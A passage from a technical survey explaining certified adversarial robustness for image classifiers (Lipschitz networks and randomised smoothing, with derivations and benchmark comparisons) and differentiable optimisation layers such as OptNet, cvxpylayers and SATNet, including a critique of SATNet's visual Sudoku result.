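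LipNeXt's main contribution is its size. On ImageNet, its two-billion-parameter version reached 57.0% accuracy on unaltered images and 41.2% certified accuracy at a radius of 36/255. The advantage at that radius is slight, since BRONet had already reached 40.7% with 86 million parameters, although it used generated images and LipNeXt did not on ImageNet. The advantage is larger at a radius of 1, where a separately trained LipNeXt model reached 41.0% accuracy on unaltered images and 22.4% certified accuracy. The best earlier Lipschitz network in the comparison had 14.2% certified accuracy at that radius, with about a fortieth as many parameters.

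*On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* lists the eight-point gain at radius 1 among improvements published without a confidence interval. The gain is probably too large to be due to chance, since the certified accuracy of Trockman and Kolter's CIFAR-10 network had a standard deviation of only 0.36 points across five training runs.

Rounding is a more serious concern. Hu and colleagues train in a 16-bit number format that keeps only two or three significant digits. Brau and colleagues warn that whether the bound is valid then depends on the arithmetic used in the whole pipeline, including training.

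### Whether the constraint costs expressive power

Even the best of these networks has a certified accuracy much lower than the accuracy of ordinary networks on unaltered images. One possible reason is that slowly changing functions cannot fit complicated data. This is true when a network predicts a quantity, because no 1-Lipschitz function can fit a curve with a slope steeper than 1.

Classification depends only on which score is highest, so dividing the last layer of any network by the network's Lipschitz constant gives a 1-Lipschitz network that makes the same predictions. *Pay attention to your loss* (2021) concludes that 1-Lipschitz networks can learn decision boundaries of any complexity. However, the rescaled network may still have tiny certificates, so 1-Lipschitz networks also need to be able to produce large ones.

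With two classes, an ideal score always exists, namely the distance to the decision boundary, counted as positive on one side and negative on the other. Moving the input by r changes this score by at most r, so it is 1-Lipschitz, and its absolute value is the largest safe radius. For example, if one class consists of the numbers between −1 and 1, the ideal score is 1 − |x|.

A plain ReLU network whose layers each have a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 cannot compute even |x|. The natural construction is |x| = relu(x) + relu(−x). Its first layer turns x into the pair (x, −x), which is √2 times as long, and adding the two results can stretch distances by another factor of √2. Scaling both layers back to a constant of 1 leaves |x|/2, so the certificates cover only half the true distance. Anil, Lucas and Grosse (2018), in *Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation*, proved more generally that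 such a network must be linear if its slope is exactly 1 almost everywhere.

This happens because a ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, which shortens the vector. Anil and colleagues replaced it with an operation that sorts the numbers within small groups, which preserves the vector's length. For example, a linear layer can map x to the pair (x/√2, −x/√2), which sorting in groups of two turns into (|x|/√2, −|x|/√2). A second linear layer then subtracts the second number from the first and divides by √2, which gives exactly |x|. Neither linear layer increases the distance between inputs. They proved that these networks can approximate every 1-Lipschitz function with a single output when the weights satisfy an ℓ∞ constraint, but the proof does not immediately extend to the ℓ2 constraint used for the certificates above.

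Murari, Furuya and Schönlieb (2025), in *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets*, proved an ℓ2 result for networks that do use ReLUs. Their layers have the form

x − τWᵀ relu(Wx + b),

which is 1-Lipschitz if τ lies between 0 and 2 divided by the square of W's largest singular value. Subtracting from x, instead of replacing it, makes up for what the ReLU discards. With W = (−1/√2, 1/√2), b = 0 and τ = 2, the layer turns a pair of numbers into their maximum and minimum, so it can sort as well. Maxima and minima of linear functions are enough to build any piecewise linear function, and these approximate all the others.

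Their first theorem leaves the network's first linear layer unconstrained, so the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants may exceed 1. A second theorem constrains every part and needs only three more neurons per layer than there are inputs, but it does not limit how many layers are needed. Both theorems concern networks with a single output. For several outputs, Murari and colleagues proved that networks of this type can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function, but not that the approximating networks are themselves 1-Lipschitz. The theorems also do not establish whether training finds good approximations.

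Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, trained a simple 1-Lipschitz network for 3,000 passes through CIFAR-10, without the usual random cropping and flipping. It classified almost every training image correctly with a certificate at a radius of 1, about seven times the usual 36/255. The network therefore had enough capacity to fit the training set robustly, but it did far worse on test images.

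They also trained one 1-Lipschitz design with two versions of a loss. The first version divided the scores by their spread, which removed any reward for wide margins. The network reached 93.2% accuracy but zero certified accuracy. With the second version, which rewarded wide margins, it reached 76.8% accuracy and 61.7% certified accuracy. The design could therefore generalise well, but not robustly.

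### Training data and generated images

Prach and Lampert concluded that the main obstacle is a shortage of data. They trained on subsets of CIFAR-10, making more passes through the smaller ones to keep computation equal. Each doubling of the data raised certified accuracy at radius 36/255 by about 5 percentage points. More computation on the same data helped much less.

They also constructed a problem in which robustness needs far more data than accuracy. Suppose each input has 20 coordinates equal to 1 or −1, and the label is an arbitrary function of them. A further coordinate reveals the label, but is so small that an attacker can set it to zero. An ordinary classifier can use this coordinate to label every unperturbed input correctly. A perfectly robust classifier also exists, but it has to give the correct label for each of about a million combinations of the other 20 coordinates. After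 50,000 examples, a learner has seen fewer than 5% of these combinations and can only guess the labels of the rest, so its robust accuracy is at most about 52% on average.

CIFAR-10 resembles this problem to some extent. Prach and Lampert removed the 512 directions in which the images vary most, leaving about 2% of the variation. An ordinary network still classified about 85% of test images correctly from what remained. An attacker can easily overwrite such faint signals, so a robust network has to rely on the stronger ones, which are harder to generalise from.

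Generated images can partly substitute for more photographs. In the table above, they raise BRONet's certified accuracy at 36/255 by almost eight points. They also make larger networks worthwhile. Enlarging LipNeXt from 64 to 256 million parameters lowered its certified accuracy at the two larger radii when it was trained without generated images, but the largest version was the best at every radius when they were added.

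The gain is still much smaller than the rule of 5 points per doubling predicts. Adding a million images to CIFAR-10's 50,000 is more than four doublings, which should add about 22 points. Prach and Lampert found that the improvement diminishes unless the network also grows, and suggest that generated images may be less useful than real ones. Generated images can also carry information from outside CIFAR-10. For one widely used set, the researchers filtered the generator's output with a model trained on 940 million other images, so the results do not show how well a network can do with CIFAR-10's photographs alone.

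## Randomised smoothing

Unlike a Lipschitz network, which needs specially designed layers, randomised smoothing works with any classifier, including a pre-trained one. It adds random noise to the input many times, runs the classifier on each noisy copy and returns the most common answer. Two nearby inputs produce almost the same distribution of noisy copies, so the classifier gives each answer in almost the same proportion for both.

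Lecuyer and colleagues were the first to use randomised smoothing as a provable defence, and they trained the first certified ImageNet classifier with it. Their analysis certified robustness only to much smaller changes than the method can withstand. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) derived the largest radius that can be certified using only the proportion of noisy copies of an input assigned to each class.

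### The certified radius

Call the original classifier f the base classifier. The smoothed classifier g returns the class c with the highest value of

P(f(x + e) = c),

where e is Gaussian noise. Each input value receives its own random number from a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation σ. Suppose that f returns class A for a share pA of the noisy copies and the runner-up, class B, for a share pB. Then g returns A for every input closer to x, in ℓ2 distance, than

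R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is less than z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33 and Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33, so with σ = 0.5, pA = 0.99 and pB = 0.01, the radius is 0.25 × 4.65, or about 1.16.

The noise is much larger than the changes it protects against. On a CIFAR-10 image, noise with σ = 0.5 typically has a length of about 28, or 24 times this radius. Cohen and colleagues suggest that the large random changes "drown out" the small adversarial one.

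### The Neyman-Pearson argument

To prove the formula, suppose an attacker moves the input a distance r in some direction, so that the cloud of noisy copies moves with it. We know only how often f returned A and B in the original cloud, so we look for the worst base classifier, which returns A for a share pA of the original cloud but for as little as possible of the shifted one.

Designing this classifier means choosing the region in which it outputs A. The region must contain a share pA of the original cloud and as little of the shifted cloud as possible. By the Neyman-Pearson lemma, which statisticians use to find the best test for telling two distributions apart, the region should consist of the points where the shifted cloud is thinnest relative to the original. For two Gaussian clouds of equal width, the ratio of the shifted density to the original depends only on how far a point lies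 in the direction of the attack, and it rises with that distance. The worst region is therefore everything on the near side of a flat boundary perpendicular to the attack.

For the near side to contain a share pA of the original cloud, the boundary must lie Φ⁻¹(pA) standard deviations beyond x. The attack moves the centre of the cloud r/σ standard deviations towards it, which leaves class A with a share of

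Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − r/σ).

By the same argument, class B's share is at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(pB) + r/σ). Class A stays ahead as long as its minimum share is larger than B's maximum share, which holds exactly when r is less than R. In the example, an attack of length 1 could reduce A's share from 99% to 63% and raise B's from 1% to 37%. An attack of length 1.16 could bring both to 50%.

The guarantee holds for every function with the given shares, so it does not depend on how many layers f has, what its weights are or whether it is a neural network. A verifier has to compute bounds through every layer, and these loosen along the way, whereas smoothing only requires running the model. Researchers have therefore also adapted smoothing to text, for instance by randomly deleting words or altering prompts.

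Cohen and colleagues also proved that the formula gives the largest radius that can be certified from the shares at x alone. For any change longer than R, some base classifier has the same shares at x but a different smoothed prediction after the change. For a particular f, however, the formula can be very conservative. They constructed a base classifier whose smoothed prediction is the same everywhere, but for which the formula gives a radius arbitrarily close to zero.

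*Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) gives a shorter proof that connects smoothing with Lipschitz networks. If p(x) is the share of noisy copies of x that the classifier assigns to a given class, then Φ⁻¹(p(x)) has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ. An attack of length r can therefore lower this value by at most r/σ for class A and raise it by at most r/σ for class B, which gives the same radius R.

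### Prediction, abstention and certification

Nobody can compute the exact shares for a deep network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate them from random samples. To make a prediction, their program:

- runs the base classifier on n noisy copies, often 100, and counts the votes for each class;
- tests whether the two leading classes could plausibly be equally common;
- returns the leader if the test rules this out at a chosen failure probability α, and otherwise abstains.

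With α = 0.001, the procedure returns a class when the vote is 70 to 30 but abstains when it is 60 to 40. The probability that it returns a class other than g's true answer is at most α.

To certify an input, the program:

- uses about 100 noisy copies to guess the leading class;
- runs 100,000 fresh copies and counts the votes for that class;
- computes a lower confidence limit on pA, which is wrong with probability at most α;
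- returns the radius σΦ⁻¹(pA), calculated with this limit, if the limit is above one half, and otherwise abstains.

The last formula comes from replacing pB with its largest possible value, 1 − pA. The program uses fresh copies because counting the first votes again would overstate the share of a class that led by luck. If the classifier assigns 99,000 of the 100,000 copies to A and σ is 0.5, the lower limit is about 0.989 and the certified radius is about 1.15, slightly less than the 1.16 for an exact share of 0.99.

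Sampling also limits the radius that can be certified. Even if all n copies get the same label, the true share could be slightly below 1, and its lower limit is α^(1/n). For 100,000 copies and α = 0.001, this limit is 0.99993, which gives a maximum radius of 3.8σ. The maximum changes slowly with the number of copies. It is about 4.35σ for a million copies, 2.5σ for a thousand and 1.5σ for a hundred.

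On an NVIDIA RTX 2080 Ti graphics card, certification took 15 seconds per CIFAR-10 picture and 110 seconds per ImageNet picture. Prediction with 100 copies took only 0.15 seconds per ImageNet picture. The program was correct on 65% of test pictures and abstained on 12%. With 10,000 copies, it was correct on 69% and abstained on 1%.

An attacker may be able to force an abstention even within the certified radius. At a distance of 1.1 in the example above, the true shares could be as close as 55% and 45%, and a hundred copies would rarely be enough to establish which is larger. The certificate guarantees that A remains the most common answer, but not that a small sample will be enough to establish this. Cohen and colleagues note that one could instead certify the smaller radius within which A leads by a chosen margin.

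### Training for noise

The formula is valid for any base classifier, but the radius is useful only if the classifier classifies noisy pictures correctly. Networks trained on clean pictures often don't, so Cohen and colleagues trained their base classifiers on noisy copies of the training pictures. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) shows that certified accuracy drops sharply without noise in training.

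The best ImageNet classifier from Cohen and colleagues for an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 had a certified accuracy of 49% and an accuracy of 67% on unaltered images. At the time, no other certified defence had worked on full-size ImageNet images. Smoothing also did better on CIFAR-10 than the dual bounds of Wong and colleagues. It won at all but the smallest radii when both methods used the same network design, and at every radius when smoothing used a larger network. Cohen and colleagues attributed this partly to the way training with the dual bounds leaves much of a network unused.

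A larger σ allows larger certified radii but obscures more of the picture. At σ = 0.25, no radius above 0.95 can be certified with 100,000 noisy copies. At σ = 1, Cohen and colleagues could certify 12% of ImageNet pictures at a radius of 3, but accuracy on unaltered pictures fell to 44%.

Salman and colleagues improved the results by training on attacks against the smoothed classifier. For each training picture, they averaged the base network's class probabilities over a few noise samples and used PGD to find a nearby picture with a lower average probability for the correct class. They trained the network on noisy copies of that picture. Ordinary adversarial training of the base network worked noticeably worse, because its attacks did not target the average. Certified accuracy on ImageNet rose to 56% at a radius of 0.5 and from 19% to 28% at a radius of 2. The certificates remain valid even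 though the attack is a heuristic, because they come from the same sampling procedure as before.

### Removing the noise first

A denoiser, a network that removes noise from images, lets randomised smoothing use an existing classifier without retraining it. The denoiser and the classifier together form the base classifier, so the proof applies unchanged. An early version from 2020, with specially trained denoisers, certified only 33% of ImageNet images at a radius of 0.5.

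In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, Carlini, Tramèr, Kolter and colleagues (2022) instead used a diffusion model to remove the noise. Diffusion models generate pictures by starting from noise and removing it in many small steps, so they are already trained to recover pictures from Gaussian noise. Carlini and colleagues found the step that corresponds to noise of size σ, rescaled the noisy picture to match, and passed the model's estimate of the clean picture to a standard classifier. This raised certified accuracy to 71.1% at a radius of 0.5, without any retraining.

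They ran the diffusion model only once per noisy copy. Each step in the usual chain adds a little fresh noise and can destroy information about the original, although the chain gives better results when generating a picture from nothing. One-shot denoising was more accurate and took hundreds of times less computation. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) likewise reports that extra denoising steps increase the variation in the result and reduce accuracy on unaltered pictures.

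Even a good denoiser misestimates the noise. Its output equals the original picture plus σ times that error, so errors distort the picture more at high noise levels. In *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) retrained the classifier to withstand these errors. For each training picture, they adjusted the random noise by a gradient step so that the denoised result misled the classifier more, then trained the classifier on that result. The table shows certified accuracy on ImageNet. The "unaltered" column refers to the classifier used at radius 0.5.

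| Method | Unaltered | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.5 | Radius 2 | Radius 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues | 67% | 49% | 29% | 19% | 12% |
| Salman and colleagues | 65% | 56% | 37% | 28% | 20% |
| Carlini and colleagues | 82.8% | 71.1% | 38.1% | 29.5% | 13.1% |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues | 79% | 74% | 56% | 40% | 29% |

The last row is based on only 100 test images, so each figure has a margin of error of up to ten percentage points. The three-point lead at radius 0.5 could easily be due to chance, but the gains at radii of 1.5 and 3 are larger. The classifier had 87 million parameters, compared with 305 million for the one Carlini and colleagues used. Both methods benefited from large pretrained models, which the 2019 methods did not have.

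Smoothing does much better than Lipschitz networks at these radii. At a radius of 1, Hedayatnia and colleagues reached 64% with smoothing, while Hu and colleagues reached 22.4% with a Lipschitz network, whose certificate is deterministic.

### Choosing the noise for each input

All of these methods use one noise level σ for every picture, although some pictures remain recognisable under much more noise than others. A program cannot just choose σ for each input, because an attacker's change might alter the choice and invalidate the certificate. Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, proved that the radius is still valid if σ stays constant throughout the certified ball. In their method, one smoothed classifier chooses σ and a second uses that σ to classify the picture. The certified radius of the final prediction is the smaller of the two classifiers' radii. The two failure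 probabilities add up, so each classifier gets half of the total allowance.

To train the first classifier, Sun and colleagues estimated which noise level gave each training picture the largest radius. Their method improved accuracy over earlier ways of adapting the noise by 15.6% to 20% on CIFAR-10 at radii between 0.5 and 1, and by 8.6% to 17.1% on ImageNet. These gains are relative, so a 20% improvement on an accuracy of 40% would be eight percentage points. Inference takes about 60% more computation than with standard smoothing.

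The base classifier can also be an ensemble of networks, since the proof still holds. Sadig, Maleki and colleagues (2026), in *CEAR*, trained each member with a different amount of noise and gave more weight to members with higher certified accuracy. They report better average results than earlier ensembles, especially at large radii, but every noisy copy of the input has to pass through every network.

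### A guarantee with a failure probability

A smoothing certificate can be wrong if the random sample is misleading. Hu and colleagues argue that even a failure rate below 0.1% makes the method unsuitable for security-critical uses, and that reducing the rate requires many more noisy copies.

When the classifier gives every noisy copy the same label, the number of copies needed to certify a given radius grows only with the logarithm of 1/α, so reducing the failure probability α from one in a thousand to one in a billion takes three times as many. If the number is fixed at 100,000, the same reduction lowers the largest radius that can be certified from 3.8σ to 3.5σ. Cohen and colleagues found that certified accuracy was not very sensitive to α. However, the failure probability never reaches zero, and it applies to each certificate separately, so a system that issues a billion certificates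 at the stricter level might still issue a wrong one. It also holds only if the attacker cannot predict the noise.

The published accuracies need a similar correction, because a few of the certificates behind them could be wrong. Cohen and colleagues derived a formula for this correction. It shows with 99.9% confidence that their figure of 49% on 500 ImageNet images should be at least 48%.

The number of passes through the network is a more serious obstacle. Carlini and colleagues' CIFAR-10 system processed 825 noisy copies per second on a powerful graphics processor. At that rate, 100,000 copies take about two minutes, while a Lipschitz network needs only one pass. Some researchers save time by varying the number of copies per input or by using more efficient confidence limits.

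Lin and colleagues eliminate the noisy passes entirely. They treat all but the last layer of the network as linear near the input, calculate approximately how noise would spread the scores, and sample from a simple distribution fitted to the result. This is up to 494 times faster than standard smoothing on small devices such as a Raspberry Pi. They say the method preserves the guarantee, but the confidence limit covers only the sampling from the fitted distribution. If that distribution overstates how often the real network would return the leading class, the certified radius may be too large. The linear approximation is also least reliable for large changes to the input, such as those made by smoothing noise.

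### The base model remains vulnerable

Randomised smoothing certifies the smoothed classifier g, while the original model f may be as easy to fool as before. *Position* (2025) describes the process as reinterpreting the model as a smoothed classifier, which then receives the certificate. A company that certified g but deployed f to save time would have no guarantee.

The smoothed classifier g can be used directly, and a hundred noisy copies of the input are often enough if only a prediction is needed. However, g is usually less accurate than the original classifier on unaltered inputs. On ImageNet, Carlini and colleagues started with a classifier that was 88.6% accurate, and their smoothed version for a radius of 0.5 was 82.8% accurate. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell from 97.9% to 88.1%, or to 91.2% when they retrained the classifier on denoised images.

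### Large inputs and ℓ∞ changes

The formula for R gives an ℓ2 radius. An ℓ∞ ball is certified if it lies inside a certified ℓ2 ball. Changing each of d input values by t gives a change of ℓ2 length t√d, so the certified ℓ∞ radius is the ℓ2 radius divided by √d. An ℓ2 radius of 1.16 corresponds to an ℓ∞ radius of about 5/255 on CIFAR-10, where √d is 55, but to less than 1/255 on a standard ImageNet picture with 150,528 values, where √d is 388.

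Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, asked whether a different kind of noise could avoid this. Their proof uses a base classifier that depends only on the sum of the input values. If an attacker raises every value by t, the sum rises by td. Independent noise partly cancels in the sum, so the standard deviation of the sum is only σ√d. The attack therefore moves the sum by t√d/σ standard deviations, and the t needed to change the prediction shrinks as 1/√d. They proved that this holds for any symmetric, continuous noise that is independent and identically distributed across the input values. Uniform noise is worse, with an ℓ∞ radius that shrinks as 1/d.

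The limit is not severe on small images. On CIFAR-10, an ℓ∞ ball of radius 2/255 fits inside an ℓ2 ball of radius 0.44. Carlini and colleagues certified 65.5% of images at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, so at least that share is also safe at an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255. This is about the same as the 66% that the best MTL-IBP network achieved with a deterministic proof, and the smoothed classifier is more accurate on unaltered images, at 91.2% against 83.5%. Smoothing does worse at 8/255, which requires an ℓ2 radius of 1.74. Salman and colleagues certified about 25% of images at that radius, compared with 35.5% for MTL-IBP.

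For Gaussian noise, an upper bound on the ℓ2 radius is about 5σ in any dimension, so the radius shrinks with dimension only if larger inputs require a smaller σ. *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) argues that ℓ2 radii suffer from high dimension too, and cites this bound in a form that contains the factor 5/√d. However, that factor multiplies a typical length of the noise, which is about σ√d for Gaussian noise, so the √d cancels.

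Cohen and colleagues argue that larger images can tolerate more noise. Suppose a high-resolution classifier averages each two-by-two block of pixels, then applies a low-resolution classifier. Averaging four independent noise values halves their standard deviation, so the high-resolution classifier can use twice the noise and still make the same predictions. Its certified ℓ2 radius doubles, but so does √d, so the ℓ∞ radius stays the same instead of shrinking.

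*Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability* (2023) lists two other responses: reducing the input's dimension before smoothing, and sampling from a second noise distribution to learn more about the base classifier. However, it says that little work has addressed the problem itself.

Averaging also discards detail, which limits Cohen and colleagues' argument. Certifying an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 on a standard ImageNet picture requires an ℓ2 radius of 12.2. With 100,000 noisy copies, σ would have to be at least 3.2, more than three times the full range of a colour value. Averaging blocks of seven by seven pixels would reduce the noise to about 0.46 but shrink the picture to 32 by 32 pixels. The classifier would then have to distinguish ImageNet's 1,000 classes in noisy thumbnails.

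## Optimisation problems as network layers

Optimisation layers, the other strand of Kolter's work, make every output satisfy a set of constraints. For example, a network that divides an investor's money among several funds must output shares that add up to 1, with none negative. Ordinary training can penalise violations, but the network may still break the constraints on new data. If the last layer solves an optimisation problem with these constraints, every output satisfies them to within the solver's numerical tolerance.

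### The quadratic layer

Amos and Kolter (2017), in *OptNet*, built such a layer from a quadratic programme. Its output is the list of numbers z that minimises

½ zᵀQz + qᵀz, subject to Az = b and Gz ≤ h.

Earlier layers can compute any of Q, q, A, b, G and h from the network's input, or training can adjust them directly like ordinary weights. In the investment example, earlier layers might predict each fund's return. The vector q would contain these predictions with their signs reversed, Q would measure risk, and the solution would be the portfolio that best balances return and risk. The problem has exactly one solution if all the eigenvalues of Q are positive and the constraints do not contradict each other.

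The ReLU is a small layer of this kind, since relu(y) is the z that minimises ½(z − y)² subject to z ≥ 0. Amos and Kolter proved that their layer can reproduce any ReLU layer. It can also compute some functions, such as the maximum of three linear functions, that a network with one hidden layer of ReLUs cannot represent exactly.

### The conditions that a solution satisfies

Backpropagation requires the derivatives of the solution z with respect to the data to train the layers before this one. The solution usually has no explicit formula, but it satisfies a known set of equations and inequalities, the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions. These give each equality constraint a multiplier ν and each inequality constraint a multiplier λ, as in weak duality.

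- **Stationarity:** Qz + q + Aᵀν + Gᵀλ = 0. The first two terms are the gradient of the objective. The constraints have to balance it, or z could move in a permitted direction that lowers the objective.
- **Primal feasibility:** Az = b and Gz ≤ h, so z obeys the constraints.
- **Dual feasibility:** λ ≥ 0. An inequality can push z back towards the permitted side but cannot pull it across the boundary.
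- **Complementary slackness:** λᵢ(Gz − h)ᵢ = 0 for every inequality i. Either the constraint binds, meaning that it holds with equality, or its multiplier is zero and it has no influence on the solution.

For a convex quadratic programme, z is optimal exactly when multipliers exist that satisfy all four conditions.

Consider a layer that receives a number y and minimises ½(z − y)² subject to z ≤ 1. Its KKT equations are

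z − y + λ = 0 and λ(z − 1) = 0.

At y = 0.5 the constraint is slack, so z = 0.5 and λ = 0. At y = 2 it binds, so z = 1 and λ = 1. Now change y by a small amount dy. Differentiating the two equations gives

dz − dy + dλ = 0 and λ dz + (z − 1) dλ = 0.

At y = 0.5 the second equation becomes −0.5 dλ = 0, so the multiplier stays at zero and dz/dy = 1. At y = 2 it becomes dz = 0, so dz/dy = 0 and the multiplier changes by as much as y does.

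During training, the gradient of the loss with respect to y is the gradient with respect to z multiplied by dz/dy. This derivative is 1 when the constraint is slack and 0 when it binds, so a binding constraint blocks the gradient. Suppose the correct output is 0.8 but the network has computed y = 2. The output of 1 is too high, but lowering y slightly would not change it, so this example does not train the earlier layers to lower y. If the limit of 1 is a trainable number h, then dz/dh = 1 at this point, and training can lower the limit instead. With several variables, a binding constraint stops z from crossing its boundary, but z can still move along it. If the constraints hold z in a corner, small changes to q have no effect on z.

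At y = 1 the constraint binds but its multiplier is zero. The second equation then becomes 0 = 0, and the derivative jumps from 1 to 0. Amos and Kolter proved that such points form a set of measure zero if Q has only positive eigenvalues and the rows of A are linearly independent, so randomly chosen data would almost never produce one.

### One linear solve for every gradient

The general case works in the same way. Differentiating the KKT equations gives

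Q dz + Gᵀdλ + Aᵀdν = −(dQ z + dq + dGᵀλ + dAᵀν),

λᵢ(G dz)ᵢ + (Gz − h)ᵢ dλᵢ = −λᵢ(dG z − dh)ᵢ,

A dz = −(dA z − db).

The left-hand sides contain the unknown changes in the solution, and the right-hand sides contain the changes in the data. One could change each entry of the data in turn and solve for dz, but a problem with 100 variables and 100 inequalities has more than 20,000 entries. Backpropagation needs only the effect of each entry on the loss. Let M be the matrix of coefficients on the left and g the gradient of the loss with respect to z. The layer solves a single linear system,

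Mᵀ(d_z, d_λ, d_ν) = −(g, 0, 0),

and reads off all the gradients. In the table, λ∘d_λ is the entry-by-entry product.

| Data | Gradient of the loss |
|---|---|
| q | d_z |
| b | −d_ν |
| h | −λ∘d_λ |
| Q | ½(d_z zᵀ + z d_zᵀ) |
| A | d_ν zᵀ + ν d_zᵀ |
| G | (λ∘d_λ) zᵀ + λ d_zᵀ |

In the one-variable example at y = 2, the system gives d_z = 0 and d_λ = −g. The gradient with respect to q = −y is therefore zero, and the gradient with respect to the limit h is g, as before. The formula in *OptNet* for the gradient with respect to G has an extra factor of λ in its last term. *Differentiable Convex Optimization Layers in Neural Architectures* (Katyal, 2024) gives the correct version.

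OptNet finds z with an interior-point method, which approaches the solution by solving a series of linear systems. The slow part of each step is factorising a matrix, which takes time proportional to the cube of its size. The matrix in the last step is essentially a symmetric version of M, so the layer can reuse its factorisation in the backward pass, which then adds almost no time.

### Unrolling the solver instead

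The older alternative, unrolling, treats each step of the solver as a network layer and backpropagates through all of them. Suppose a layer minimises ½(z − y)² without constraints, by gradient descent from z = 0 with a step size of 0.1. After ten steps z is about 0.65y, so unrolling gives a derivative of about 0.65 with respect to y, while the true solution, z = y, has a derivative of 1. More steps reduce the error but require more computation and memory. With constraints, many solvers also project z back onto the permitted set after each step, and backpropagating through this projection can be difficult.

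Implicit differentiation uses only the final solution, so it works with any solver and does not need to store the solver's intermediate steps. However, its formulas assume that the solver has reached the solution. If the solver stops early, they do not give the derivative of the layer's actual output, whereas unrolling still gives it exactly.

### The experiments of 2017

Amos and Kolter's main demonstration was 4×4 Sudoku, in which every row, column and 2×2 block must contain the numbers 1 to 4. Four entries of z represented each cell, one for each possible number. The digits already filled in determined q, and the only inequality was z ≥ 0. The layer had to learn suitable equality constraints from 9,000 puzzles and their solutions, without being given the rules. It learnt most of them within three passes through the data and did much better on 1,000 new puzzles than a ten-layer convolutional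 network, which overfitted the training puzzles. But such a layer guarantees only the constraints it has learnt, which may not match the real rules exactly.

Another experiment removed noise from signals made of flat segments. The standard method, total variation denoising, looks for a signal that is close to the noisy one but has few jumps between neighbouring values. At its best setting, it had a mean squared error of 16.5 on test signals, compared with 29.8 for an ordinary network. An optimisation layer that started from the standard method and adjusted its matrix of differences reduced the error to 14.4. When the same matrix started from random values, the error was 53.3, so the layer's success depended on a good starting point. Amos and Kolter acknowledged that these layers need more tuning than usual. One reason is that many different settings describe the same problem. For example,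 doubling a row of G and the matching entry of h leaves the constraint unchanged.

The layer was practical because its solver handled a batch of problems at once on a graphics processor. It solved 128 problems, each with 100 variables and 100 inequalities, in 0.18 seconds. Gurobi, a leading commercial solver, took 4.7 seconds to solve them one at a time on an ordinary processor. Problem size was still limited because solving time grows with the cube of the number of variables, so doubling them makes solving take about eight times as long. Amos and Kolter put the practical limit at just under 1,000 variables, and much lower for real-time use.

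### Layers for other convex problems

OptNet requires the user to write a problem as a quadratic programme in matrix form. *Differentiable Convex Optimization Layers* (Agrawal, Amos and colleagues, 2019) removed this requirement for a much larger class of convex problems. The user describes the problem in CVXPY, a Python package with notation close to ordinary mathematics, and turns it into a layer with a few lines of code.

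The software first translates the problem into a cone programme, which minimises a linear function of x while keeping b − Ax inside a cone, a set that contains every positive multiple of each of its points. Suppose the problem is to minimise ‖Fx − g‖ + w‖x‖, where F, g and w come from earlier layers. The software adds two variables, t₁ and t₂, and changes the problem to minimising t₁ + wt₂ subject to ‖Fx − g‖ ≤ t₁ and ‖x‖ ≤ t₂. The pairs (t, v) with ‖v‖ ≤ t form a cone, so the problem now has the required form.

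Backpropagation also has to pass through this translation. Agrawal and colleagues restricted how the user may write the parameters, so that the data of the cone programme are always a linear function of the parameters plus a constant. For instance, the product of two parameters p₁p₂ is not allowed, but the user can add a variable s, require s = p₂ and write p₁s instead. The translation is then multiplication by a fixed sparse matrix, which the software computes once, and the backward pass multiplies by its transpose. Gradients pass through the cone solver itself by implicit differentiation. Where the derivative does not exist, the software uses a least-squares answer instead, which Agrawal and colleagues call a heuristic.

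They found the general layer about as fast as OptNet's specialised solver on quadratic programmes. Later tests on larger problems were less favourable to the general layer, as described below.

### SATNet and the dispute over what it learnt

*SATNet* (Wang, Donti, Kolter and colleagues, 2019) presents a layer for logical rules. The layer approximately solves MAXSAT, the problem of choosing true or false for each variable so that as many clauses as possible are true. Its trainable weights represent the clauses, so the layer can learn the rules during training.

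A variable that must be either true or false cannot change gradually, so SATNet represents each variable by a vector of length 1. A vector that points in a fixed "truth direction" means true, one that points the opposite way means false, and a perpendicular one stands for a probability of one half. This turns the problem into a semidefinite programme. The solver adjusts one vector at a time while holding the others fixed, and a similar procedure computes the gradients.

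On ordinary 9×9 Sudoku, SATNet learnt from 9,000 examples and solved 98.3% of 1,000 new puzzles. A convolutional network solved at most 15.1%, and OptNet made little progress after several days of training. SATNet did equally well when the researchers scrambled the order of its inputs, which suggests that it learnt the logical relations without relying on the layout of the grid.

The dispute concerns a harder version, visual Sudoku, in which handwritten digits replace the known numbers. A convolutional network read the digits and passed its predictions to SATNet, and the combined system solved 63.2% of new puzzles. The convolutional network was expected to read 99.2% of digits correctly, and a puzzle had 36.2 given digits on average, so even a perfect Sudoku solver would have solved only about 75% of the puzzles. Wang and colleagues described the system as learning the rules directly from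 pictures.

Chang, Flokas and colleagues found in *Assessing SATNet's Ability to Solve the Symbol Grounding Problem* (2023, circulating by 2021) that SATNet's training on visual Sudoku had included labels for the given digits. The training loss covered all 81 cells, including those given in the puzzle. With symbolic inputs this makes no difference, because SATNet copies the given cells unchanged. With pictures, the loss compares the digit reader's guesses with the correct digits and so trains the reader on labelled examples. When Chang and colleagues removed the given cells from the loss, accuracy on visual Sudoku fell to 0%. Even with the labels, eight of their ten training runs failed completely. The result for symbolic Sudoku still held, at 97.6% accuracy.

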